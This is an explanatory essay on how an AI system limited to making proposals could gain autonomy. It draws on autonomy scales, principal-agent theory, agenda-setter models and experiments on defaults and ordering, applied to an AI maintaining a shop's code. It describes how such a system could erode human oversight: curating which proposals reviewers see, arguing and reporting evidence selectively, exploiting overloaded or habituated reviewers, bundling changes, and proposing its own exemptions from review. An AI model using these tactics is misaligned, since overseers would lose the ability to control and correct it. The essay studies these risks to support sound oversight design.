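# How an AI system that can only make proposals could still gain autonomy

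## What a proposal-only system is and how its autonomy can grow

A proposal-only system is an AI system whose outputs take effect only if someone or something else approves them. Examples include a coding assistant that drafts changes for an engineer to accept and a program that recommends treatments only a doctor can order. The person who approves or rejects a proposal is the reviewer. The system has no write access, meaning it cannot directly change files, settings, accounts or equipment.

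A system that can only make proposals may still end up determining most of what happens, even though people must approve its proposals. Its proposals may also lead people to drop the approval requirement altogether.

### One proposal, from draft to execution

Suppose a small company runs an online shop and has an AI system look after its software. The system can read the code, and it finds that the library handling card payments is out of date. It writes a patch, which is a list of lines to delete and lines to insert, and describes what the patch does, why it matters now and which tests it passed. The patch goes into a queue. An engineer opens it, reads some or all of it, and may run a test of her own before she approves it, rejects it or sends it back. If she approves it, a separate deployment program installs the patch on the live shop, using passwords that the AI system doesn't have. A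 log records the proposal, her decision and what happened afterwards.

Because the system has no write access, a rejected patch changes nothing. The system cannot alter the shop while everyone is asleep, or faster than people can respond. It also cannot enlarge its own permission set, the kinds of action it may take without approval, because that list is in a settings file it cannot edit. All this assumes that the gate works. Bypassing it by technical means is a separate problem for computer security.

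But before the engineer opens the patch, the system has already picked the problem, selected one fix out of several, chosen what to test and written the account she is about to read. She then approves the patch, rejects it or asks for another draft. She doesn't see the problems the system passed over or the fixes it discarded. Once she approves the patch, it runs with the company's full authority, whatever it contains.

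The system can also propose an edit to the settings file so that library updates no longer need review. This is a legitimate proposal and needs approval like any other. A system that can only make proposals now can therefore gain broader permissions later.

### Where such a system sits on two scales

Engineers were ranking ways to divide work between people and machines long before modern AI. The best-known scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of people remotely controlling undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Later writers usually present the scale with ten levels.

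| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lays out the full range of options |
| 3 | Cuts the range down to a few |
| 4 | Puts forward a single option |
| 5 | Carries out that option once the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if someone asks |
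| 9 | Acts, and reports at its own discretion |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Levels 2 to 5 are proposal-only. At level 4, the person still has to carry out the proposal herself. At level 5, where the payments patch belongs, it is carried out automatically once she approves it. Level 6 is no longer proposal-only because silence starts to count as consent. In practice, the difference between levels 5 and 6 can be small. A level 5 reviewer who approves everything within seconds will let through much the same actions as a level 6 reviewer who never uses the veto.

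The scale has long had critics. Thomas Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman quotes this remark and makes a broader objection. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that a single line from "human does it" to "computer does it" wrongly implies that every gain in automation reduces human control. He puts the two on separate axes to show designers that both can be high at once. A modern camera, for example, automates a great deal and still leaves the photographer in control. Separate axes also allow for a worse case, in which human control declines while the nominal level of automation stays the same.

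*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The shop's system has a high level of automation in the first three stages and little in the fourth. Withholding write access restricts only the fourth stage, and most of the ways such a system could gain autonomy involve the other three.

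The newer scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published, and it grades AI agents by the role left to the user:

1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps when asked. It may suggest actions, but it does not execute them until the user approves.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over its part at any time.
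3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. The user may have no direct way to take control.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants a signature for something consequential.
5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The shop's system has the execution rights of level 1 and something like the initiative of level 3 or 4. As at level 1, nothing runs until the user approves it. But at level 1 the user does the long-term planning, whereas the shop's system finds its own problems and plans its own fixes. Sending every proposal to a reviewer doesn't make it a level 4 agent, even though the user at that level is called an "approver", because a level 4 agent does most of its work without asking anyone.

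*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each step. This distinction is useful because it shows that capable systems need not become independent. The essay proposes that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, and that developers renew the certificate when the agent's specifications or environment change. This leaves a gap, because a reviewer who stops reading closely changes neither the specifications nor, on most readings, the environment, and so would not prompt a renewal. The essay's open questions do include how misaligned agents, meaning agents whose objectives conflict with their users', might exploit disengaged users to gain more autonomy.

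### Two meanings of gaining autonomy

A system can gain autonomy when its permissions grow, so that actions that used to need approval no longer do. It can also gain autonomy while its permissions stay the same, by acquiring more real authority (effective control over what is decided) while the reviewer keeps formal authority (the recognised right to decide). Both terms come from economics, where Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole built a model around them.

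For example, on 1 March the shop's team enlarges the system's permission set by editing the settings so that library updates install without review. Anyone can look up the date of the edit, and the team can reverse it in a minute.

The system's real authority can grow even if nobody changes its settings all year. In January the engineer reads each patch, runs her own tests, and sometimes asks for a different fix. By December she reads only the description and approves within a few seconds. The log still lists her as the approver of every patch, but what happens to the shop's software now depends almost entirely on what the system proposes. This shift happened gradually, without anyone choosing it.

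A borderline case arises when the team replaces the engineer with an automated test suite for library updates, and any update that passes goes live. Formally, the permission set has not grown, because a separate check still approves each update and the definition allows "something else" to do the approving. That reading seems right if an outside firm wrote the tests and they regularly fail bad updates. But if the AI system wrote most of the tests, through earlier proposals that the engineer approved with little scrutiny, then the system is largely checking its own work, and "approval" overstates what the tests provide. A sensible question is whether such a check can still fail a proposal on grounds that the system did not supply.

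Neither kind of growth is harmful in itself. Some classes of change are safe enough to skip review. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about much higher stakes, arguing that delegation alone does not amount to a permanent loss of human control, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In the shop, control depends on whether the team could start reviewing library updates again and would notice a reason to.

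### Why people choose this arrangement

Accountability is part of the appeal of a proposal-only system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* recommends its lowest level of autonomy for high-stakes work that requires a lot of expertise, where someone may be legally liable for an agent's mistakes.

The idea also has an older source in speculation about machines far more capable than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry on the AI safety discussion site LessWrong. The standard treatment is *Thinking inside the box* (2012), in which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom define an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by giving answers. They thought that even so narrow a system presented considerable challenges, and they discussed social engineering, in which the oracle uses its answers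 to manipulate the people who consult it. Later designs, such as counterfactual oracles and Scientist AI, try to remove any incentive for this. A proposal-only system closely resembles an oracle, because each proposal answers the question "what should we do next?" in a form ready to run.

European law gives a further reason. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, particularly with systems that make recommendations for people to decide on. So the drafters did not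 consider a human decision at the end of the process enough protection.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. Its closest requirement applies to remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those that fall under product-safety law. It gives late technical standards as the main reason for the delay. An online shop's maintenance software would probably not count as high-risk in any case. The shop reviews proposals by choice and can stop at any time.

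### A running example

The numbers in this example are invented. The system proposes 1,000 software changes a month to the shop's small team. Twenty of them are harmful because they open a security hole, lose customer records or charge a card twice, and nobody knows in advance which ones they are. The team may exempt a class of change from review once it trusts that class.

At ten minutes per change, review takes about 167 hours a month, roughly one engineer's full-time work. That workload gives the team a reason to exempt some changes from review, even before anyone argues for doing so.

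The catch rate, the share of harmful proposals that reviewers reject, measures review quality better than accuracy does. If 20 of 1,000 proposals are harmful, an engineer who approves every proposal unread makes the right call 980 times, but her catch rate is zero. At a catch rate of 80%, reviewers stop 16 harmful changes and 4 reach the shop.

Suppose next that 400 of the 1,000 changes are library updates, including 2 of the 20 harmful ones. If the team exempts library updates from review, both harmful updates get through. Reviewers now face 600 changes, 18 of them harmful. If they still catch 80%, another 3.6 get through on average, for a total of 5.6, up from 4 before the exemption. If the time they save lifts their catch rate to 90%, only 1.8 get through and the total is 3.8. The exemption reduces the total only if the catch rate rises above about 89%.

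Granting the system more freedom could thus make the shop a little safer, if the figures are right. The team, though, has no direct view of the figure 2. It has to estimate it from changes that the system chose to propose, with descriptions and test results that the system supplied, and from the verdicts of reviewers who have grown used to the system. That leaves five routes by which the system could gain autonomy without write access:

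1. Choice of proposals: the system determines which changes reach the queue and which never do, and so sets the menu from which the team picks.
2. Argument: the case it makes for a change can win approval that the change would not have won on its merits.
3. Evidence: it can report, or bother to gather, only those true findings that favour a change.
4. Reviewers' habits: after hundreds of sound proposals people read less closely, and in time they may lose the skill to judge.
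5. Track record: a long run of good outcomes gives the team grounds to exempt a class of change from review, even where past proposals are a poor guide to later ones.

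## The right to decide and the power to decide

People in organisations often hold the right to decide without controlling the decision. Shareholders elect a board, but the top executives may dominate it, and those executives approve much of what their divisions propose. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains such cases with a model of one boss and one subordinate. The paper is about companies and governments, but its subordinate is in much the same position as a proposal-only AI system, since he investigates, recommends and waits for an answer.

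### The model

A principal (she) hires an agent (he) to look into several possible projects. They will carry out at most one. Each project would bring her a profit and him a private benefit, such as perks, new skills or a chance to show his ability. At the start, all the projects look alike to both of them, and some would be so bad that neither wants to pick one blindly.

Both then investigate. The agent learns the payoffs of every project with probability e and otherwise learns nothing. The principal learns them with probability E. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, at a cost that climbs steeply near certainty. The principal keeps formal authority, so there are three possible outcomes:

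- With probability E, she knows the payoffs and picks her own favourite project, whatever he recommends.
- With probability (1 − E)e, only he knows them. He recommends his favourite and she accepts it.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither knows anything and no project goes ahead.

The agent has real authority in the second outcome, so (1 − E)e measures how much of it he has. The principal could still refuse, but she would have to do nothing or guess. Accepting his favourite is better as long as it is worth something to her on average.

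How much it is worth depends on how far their interests agree, which the model calls congruence. If her favourite project earns her B, she expects his favourite to earn her αB. If his favourite gives him b, he expects hers to give him βb. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1, and at 1 the two always want the same project. Their expected payoffs are:

- Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her investigation
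- Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − the cost of his investigation

In the shop, the engineer is the principal and the AI system is the agent. The table compares an engineer who rarely learns enough to form her own view with one who often does. Both cases assume that the system usually understands the options (e = 0.9).

| Outcome | E = 0.1 | E = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's own choice goes ahead | 0.10 | 0.60 |
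| The system's choice goes ahead | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Nothing goes ahead | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Both engineers have the same formal authority because each is allowed to reject any patch. E measures understanding, so an engineer who opens every patch can still have an E of 0.1 if she rarely learns enough to prefer a different fix.

The system can hold real authority without any loss to the engineer if the two always agree. Otherwise, she loses (1 − E)e(1 − α)B compared with getting her favourite option each time the system decides.

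### Closer checking and initiative

The agent benefits from his effort to investigate only when the principal fails to learn the payoffs herself, so the more she checks, the less reason he has to investigate. Aghion and Tirole call this effort "initiative", and the central trade-off in their model is between his initiative and her control.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose investigating costs the agent be²/2, a made-up function that leads him to choose e = 1 − E. Set B at 1 and α at 0.8, so that his favourite project is usually good for her too. At E = 0.1 he chooses e = 0.9, and her expected profit before the cost of checking is 0.748. If she raised E to 0.6 and he kept working as before, her profit would rise to 0.888. But he cuts his effort to 0.4, so her profit is only 0.728, slightly less than when she checked much less. With a less trustworthy agent, at α = 0.5, the same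 change raises her profit from 0.505 to 0.68.

This differs from ordinary monitoring, where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, so closer checks on embezzlement simply reduce embezzlement. Some of the engineer's work is like that, such as making sure no patch exposes customer passwords.

An AI system probably doesn't work less hard after people overrule it. A deployed model will put as much work into its thousandth patch as its first, unless its instructions, memory or further training include information about earlier rejections. If e stays at 0.9, the engineer gets the full gain from closer checking and loses one of the main reasons for leaving a subordinate alone.

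There is a little direct evidence on this. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran 240 trials with two language models on 60 tasks with checkable results. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that changed the resources available to the models raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. An experiment of this size could miss a small effect of wording, and the models may have done better simply because they had more computing power. A system's initiative could still fall, because a company that rejects most of its proposals may pay for less investigation.

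### What raises a subordinate's real authority

Aghion and Tirole list six factors that raise a subordinate's real authority while the boss keeps the right to decide: overload, lenient rules, urgency, reputation, performance measurement and having several superiors. The factors that make checking harder or less worthwhile for the boss apply well to AI, because the reviewer is still a person with limited time, but those that work by motivating the subordinate apply less well.

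Overload is the clearest case. A boss with more subordinates has less attention for each, so E falls. If the shop's system starts sending 3,000 proposals a month instead of 1,000 and nobody joins the engineer, she has just over three minutes for each one instead of ten. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes more generally that review capacity doesn't grow because a fleet of agents can write more patches. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who glances at an AI draft, judges its risk and then decides how long to spend on it. Her first impression of the risk therefore comes from text the AI wrote. As her time becomes scarcer, she checks only the riskier-looking drafts and spends less time on those.

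Aghion and Tirole recommend some overload. In their model, a firm does best by hiring past the point where another subordinate would pay for himself, because subordinates work harder when their boss is too busy to interfere. They remark that playing golf would also keep her from interfering, but nobody would believe she'd keep playing. If an AI system's effort doesn't depend on being left alone, overloading its reviewer has no such benefit.

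The effect of urgency in the model also applies to AI systems. In the model, a product earns money only until a better one replaces it, so the boss loses profit while she investigates. The shorter the product's life, the sooner she gives up and approves. If she trusts the agent enough, she approves without checking at all. An engineer is in the same position when an AI system proposes a patch for a security hole that criminals are already using, and the system itself wrote the explanation of why the patch can't wait.

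Having several superiors can weaken checking because each leaves it to the others. If n partners split the profits equally, each receives only 1/n of what her own checking earns. Under simple assumptions about the effort checking takes, the partners together then learn less than a single owner would. But if each person can do a little checking without effort and no more than that, adding people increases the total amount of checking. A rule that two engineers must approve each patch therefore helps only if both read the patch.

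The paper's abstract mentions lenient rules, but the paper doesn't model them separately. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) argues that an AI system can gain influence through organisational rules without any change in its technical abilities. If the shop required a written reason for every rejection but none for an approval, the rule would favour the system's proposals and immediately give it real authority.

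In this model, the reputation is the boss's. She may become known for overruling subordinates only on important matters, which encourages them to keep working on smaller ones. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping because she knows what she is giving up. An engineer might adopt the same policy to save time, but it can't encourage a system that keeps no memory of past reviews.

Measuring an agent's performance can give the agent more real authority because it allows pay to depend on results. An agent with a share of the profits investigates more and has more to recommend, and the boss checks less. Aghion and Tirole use this effect to explain why General Electric's head office in the 1980s left its mature businesses to budgets and bonuses but involved itself closely in aerospace and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. An AI system receives no bonus, but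 a trusted set of tests may still lead the engineer to read less of what it proposes, which gives the system more real authority without motivating it.

A careful and unbiased reviewer would respond to these pressures too. In the model, the value to the principal of a little more checking is (1 − αe)B, so the principal has less reason to check a better system. With e at 0.9, that value falls by about two thirds as α rises from 0.5 to 0.9. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar result for a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to verify the output. A tiny difference in the worker's ability to verify can switch her from doing the work herself to delegating all of it, perhaps with no checking. This may be rational for her but bad for her employer, who bears more of the losses from errors.

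Replacing the human reviewer with an AI one doesn't remove the problem. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer received drafts by another AI model, along with the expected error rate. In one condition, a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it carried an expected loss of 30, so checking was only slightly better. The reviewer checked every line in only 54% of cases. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line.

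### Two kinds of rubber stamp

An engineer who approves 99 of every 100 patches may have almost no control over her company's software, or a great deal. She may approve them because she can't tell a good patch from a bad one, or because people don't submit bad patches that they expect her to reject. Similarly, a finance director who approves every budget can be very powerful if the department heads know exactly what she would send back.

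An agent who knows that his boss will reject his favourite project may never propose it. Aghion and Tirole therefore warn that anyone who counts how often bosses overrule subordinates must correct for this self-censorship.

A reviewer can have some of this power without understanding the proposals. Aghion and Tirole give an example in which one project would lose the principal money, and she doesn't know which. She can refuse to approve anything until the agent rules that project out. This works only with what they call hard information, which she can verify without effort. In the shop, an engineer who doesn't understand the payments library could reject any patch that lacks a test she can rerun herself. That rule would exclude some of the worst patches, and she might then approve nearly everything she sees.

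The prospect of refusal can influence an AI system's proposals only if the system has information about what the team is likely to refuse. The team might write its standards into the instructions, show the system past rejections, or train it on them. Otherwise, refusing one patch has no effect on the next. The approval rate could also be high because the system is good at its job, in which case the patches would be just as good without the engineer's review.

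The approval rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) suggests planting flawed proposals and measuring how many the reviewers override. An engineer who catches most of them clearly has some power, but the test wouldn't show whether her refusals also improve what the system proposes.

### Authority on loan

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss can give away the right to decide by contract. In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue that this is impossible inside a firm, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. The subordinate has only informal authority, which the boss lends and can take back.

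In their account, the boss promises to accept her subordinate's decisions, including some she dislikes, and he works harder because he believes her. If she breaks the promise, he stops believing her, so she keeps it while his future effort is worth more to her than getting her way today. Her temptation to break it also depends on whether she can see which decisions will hurt her.

The shop's exemption for library updates is on loan in this sense. Taking it back should be easier than taking back an employee's freedom, because the system, unlike an employee, has no trust in the team to lose. But the team would again have to find about 67 hours a month to review 400 updates. Real authority is harder to take back than a permission, because no setting controls it and the engineer has to start understanding the patches again.

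Whether anyone steps in also depends on what they would lose by doing so. Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who can stop a project after it starts, but would lose something by stopping it. She intervenes only if letting the project continue would cause her a larger loss. A long series of losses, each smaller than the loss from intervening, might therefore never lead her to step in.

### How far the comparison with an employee holds

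The expression (1 − E)e is more likely to hold for an AI system than the theory of what determines e. An employer can roughly guess what an employee wants, such as pay, promotion or an easier job. The employee's record also follows him through his career, so his future prospects affect how he works now. An AI system may have neither a career nor any wants. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) calls such systems a "partial organizational analogue", meaning that they share some of the functional problems of human organisations but lack the motivation, identity and trust that underlie people's behaviour at work.

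Identity is a particular difficulty. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that the law can give AI agents incentives of their own only if it can identify separate agents with stable, coherent goals. The shop's system might run as hundreds of short sessions, and its vendor might replace the underlying model next month, so it isn't obvious which of these a promotion would reward. Su builds the same condition into a mathematical model, in which an agent sustains high effort only if its identity and memory continue.

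Even without a private benefit, the system can have real authority and choose differently from the engineer, as long as it knows more than she does and favours a different project. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. Nobody can write down an objective completely, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. An agent may also act on information, such as a vendor's web page, that the person in charge never saw and would have rejected.

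The basic model doesn't include the vendor. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, notes that a company can change an employee's incentives but can't change the values a vendor trained into a commercial AI model. Park compared an openly available model before and after alignment training, which adjusts a model towards values its developer chooses. In scenarios with two options, the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The shop's α therefore depends partly on the vendor's decisions, and the team may be able to raise it only by changing vendors.

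Some researchers think the economic theory fits AI better than it fits people. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that developers explicitly train AI agents to optimise an objective, whereas behavioural economics has shown that people often fail to do so. The paper adds that even a full view of a model's internal states wouldn't reliably reveal its intent, so the principal would still know less than the agent. The point about intent seems sound, but the point about training is weaker, because training a system on an objective doesn't guarantee that it pursues that objective in use. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), researchers still disagree about whether AI agents exploit gaps in supervision as employees can.

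### Formal authority and influence in recent work on AI

Several papers from 2026 apply the distinction to AI, mostly by argument rather than measurement. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) propose the 9A framework for research that people and AI systems do together. It separates the activity, the actor who performs it and the authority to act on the result. In Co-Scientist, for example, AI agents generate and rank hypotheses, while a human scientist selects the ones to test in the laboratory. Zheng and colleagues treat changing an approval rule as an action that also requires authority. By that standard, the shop should decide who may approve the system's proposal to exempt library updates, and it may want someone other than the engineer whose workload the exemption would reduce.

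Zheng and colleagues also set conditions for a human approval to count as substantive. The person must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. Otherwise the approval may be only a formality. The conditions are sensible, but nobody has yet tested the framework in real research.

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) reaches a similar view of company executives. It adds that a file can name the person who signed without giving the reasons she accepted, and that very thorough documentation can make it harder to see who really decided. The shop's log names the engineer as approver of every patch but doesn't give the reasons she accepted.

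The terms sometimes change meaning when applied to AI. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) associates an AI's superior information with formal authority and a worker's grasp of context with real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, superior information gives a subordinate real authority, and only the organisation's rules give anyone formal authority. By their definitions, a well-informed AI system with no decision rights is the standard case of real authority without formal authority.

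*From Tool to Agent* (2026), an interview study, found that clinicians kept the final decision when AI suggested diagnoses. In finance, the AI system made the consequential decision and employees had to explain it to customers, so they answered for a choice they didn't control. One interviewee elsewhere in the study said that the AI's recommendation "becomes the starting point".

Pistillo and colleagues report that people at the companies building the most advanced AI still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model, although AI agents do most of the underlying work. They cite Aghion and Tirole in warning that a person may formally approve a decision without really making it. Park draws on the same theory to argue that a system can acquire real authority by choosing which options managers see, even if the managers keep the right to sign off.

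## Choosing which proposals reviewers see

Agenda control is political scientists' term for the power to choose which proposals go before voters or legislators. A committee chair who picks the motions for debate has this power, even without a vote. The chair can keep unwelcome motions from coming up without saying anything false or one-sided about any motion. In the shop, the system could describe a patch fairly, including its drawbacks, and the engineer could judge it correctly, but she still couldn't approve a better fix that never reached the queue. Argument, by contrast, works by changing her opinion of an option in front of her.

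A party that controls the agenda can get the outcome it wants even when the people deciding know exactly what every option is worth to them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, a subordinate's real authority depends on knowing more than the superior.

### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, introduced the standard account, now called the setter model. Their typical setter is a school superintendent who wants the largest budget that local voters will approve. He proposes one figure. If the voters reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The setter knows what the voters want.

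If rivals could propose other budgets, majority voting would lead to the one the median voter likes best. With only one proposal on the ballot, voters must choose between it and the fall-back. A majority will pass any budget it likes at least as much as the fall-back, so the setter proposes the largest such budget, which grows as the fall-back gets worse for voters.

One of Romer and Rosenthal's examples is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, although in a standard cost-benefit analysis the best size for a new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a project that all of them would have preferred to be cheaper. Romer and Rosenthal also suggested a test in Oregon, where a formula based on 1916 spending set how much a school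 district could levy without a vote. They predicted that districts with a low 1916 base would end up with larger budgets than similar districts with a high one.

### The offer in the shop

Suppose the shop's team is deciding what share of changes should skip review, from 0 (the team reviews every change) to 1 (it reviews none). The share is currently 0. The reviewers prefer 0.3, and they consider a share above that as bad as one equally far below it. The system makes proposals that would move the share towards 1, perhaps because its instructions are to cut waiting times.

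The reviewers want 0.3 and full review is 0, so they will accept any proposal up to 0.6, which is equally far from what they want. The system proposes 0.6, for example by letting the 400 library updates and 200 edits to page text skip review. The reviewers accept, although twice as many changes now skip review as they wanted and they are no better off than under full review. If they could amend the proposal freely, they would cut it to 0.3.

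Once 0.6 is in force, it becomes the status quo, and agenda control can take the system no further because any higher share is even further from the 0.3 the reviewers want. They will accept more only if the share they want rises above 0.6. If they came to prefer 0.5, they would still refuse 0.7. If the share they wanted rose to 0.7, they would accept up to 0.8.

The system would gain less by asking in small steps. If it first asked for 0.2 and the reviewers agreed, the new status quo would be only 0.1 from their ideal, so they would accept no more than 0.4 next time.

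The fall-back matters as much here as for the bridge. If the team exempts a fifth of changes before the system proposes anything, the most it will later accept is 0.4 instead of 0.6. An expiry date can raise that limit again. Suppose the team has settled on 0.3, but all exemptions lapse each January and the system drafts the renewal. The fall-back is then 0 again, and the team will accept up to 0.6. Romer and Rosenthal similarly worried that zero-base budgeting, which makes government programmes justify their whole budget afresh, might strengthen the agencies it was meant to restrain.

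In the model, the setter can't change the fall-back, but a system that decides how many patches to send has some influence over it. If a three-week backlog makes full review as unpleasant for the team as missing its ideal by 0.5, the team will accept a proposal of 0.8.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. He writes that any prediction requires knowing what both sides want, what the rules are, what information each side has, and whether voters look ahead. The shop's system may not know that the limit is 0.6. The reviewers may also turn down 0.6 because they expect a better offer next week.

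### Shortlists

A system with agenda control usually presents a few options rather than one, and leaves out the rest. People welcome this because they consider only a few anyway. Finding and weighing alternatives takes effort, as *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) explains for shoppers.

A good shortlist can greatly improve people's decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a wildfire-fighting game on a ten-by-ten map. At each step, an AI agent scored every burning tile and let the player put out only those that scored close to the highest. With the best cutoff, which was quite strict, players did about 30% better than people playing alone and about 2% better than the AI agent playing alone, so leaving players some choice improved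 the results.

But the players couldn't pick a tile outside the list, and the agent had learned to save as much forest as possible, which was also the players' goal. The experiment therefore didn't test how people fare when the setter (here, the agent) and the voters (the players) have different goals.

A shortlist can mislead even if it contains the best option. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which an AI assistant lists two products, one of them the best for the buyer, and comparing the two can still lead her to choose the worse one. Checking that the best fix is on the list would therefore not be enough to protect the shop's engineer.

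An AI system can also leave out options without anyone intending it. Amplifying's *How AI Coding Agents Choose Your Stack* describes tests in which a coding agent never chose Express, a long-established framework for web servers, in 119 responses about that layer of an application. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model chose the database tool Drizzle in all 29 of its JavaScript responses on that subject and never chose its rival Prisma. Amplifying links these preferences to what developers had recently been writing about. Engineers can still ask for Express if they know about it, but newcomers may never learn it was an option.

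Some of the narrowing happens well before anyone writes a list. The blogger benjosaur, who builds AI tools for government, gives the example in *Does the human still make the decision?* of software that labels the public's responses to a consultation. Officials still decide what to legislate, but the labels determine which themes they hear about and so which policies look reasonable. Ji (2026) argues more philosophically, in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, that when a system defines "need" or "risk", it helps determine which futures are available to people at all. In the shop, a system that labels a slow checkout page "cosmetic" has probably kept it out of the queue for months.

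### Defaults

A default is the option that takes effect unless someone chooses otherwise. The best figures on how defaults affect people come from an experiment by Callaway and colleagues, which Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) repeated with AI models in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*. Human players chose between baskets of prizes and spent points to see what each contained. They picked a given basket 51% of the time when it had no special status and 88% of the time when the game offered it as the default.

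The default was always the basket with the most prizes in total, and it raised players' average earnings from about 161 points to 175. But players accepted it just as often when another basket was better, so their gain depended on the experimenters having chosen a sensible default.

Replacing the human reviewer with an AI might make this worse. In Cherep and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini ended up with the default every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as susceptible as people. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

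In a review queue, approval often becomes the default because it is less work. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes workflows in which approving takes one click while rejecting takes several steps or a written justification. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar burden on 2,784 people. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure supposedly extracted by AI, and marked each figure correct or incorrect. Half of them also had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect. That group made fewer corrections and let more wrong figures through.

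Its overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% against 66% for the others, because its members also rejected fewer correct figures. That matters little for the shop, where harmful changes are so rare that a burden on rejection could raise the reviewers' accuracy while lowering the share of harmful changes they catch.

### Order

Position in a list seems to have a weaker effect than default status. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one, compared with the 20% expected by chance. When a search engine moved sponsored books up the results, 22.4% chose one. The difference between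 these two rates was not statistically significant. When the chatbot argued for the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one.

Ordering the books changed far fewer choices than arguing for them did, but hardly anyone noticed the ordering. When asked afterwards which books the chatbot had favoured, people in the neutral version scored 3.6% on average. The effect of ordering may be larger in a review queue than in a short row of books, because an engineer may run out of time before reaching the later items.

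AI reviewers respond to order too, but not in a consistent direction. In one test in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose from sets of three products. Listing a product first lowered its chance of being chosen by 16 to 37 percentage points, although the smallest of these effects was not statistically significant. Having the highest rating raised that chance by 74 to 98 points. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI agents buy from businesses, the buyers tended instead to accept early proposals. A company that uses an AI reviewer would do well to shuffle the queue and see whether the verdicts change.

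### Bundling and splitting

Suppose the engineer values a fix for double-charged cards at +5 and an exemption for database changes at −3. If the system proposes them separately, she accepts the fix and rejects the exemption. If it combines them, the proposal is worth +2 to her and she accepts it. Like the old bridge, the unfixed bug is a bad fallback that makes her accept more than she wants. She can avoid this by insisting on separate proposals, which amounts to a right to amend.

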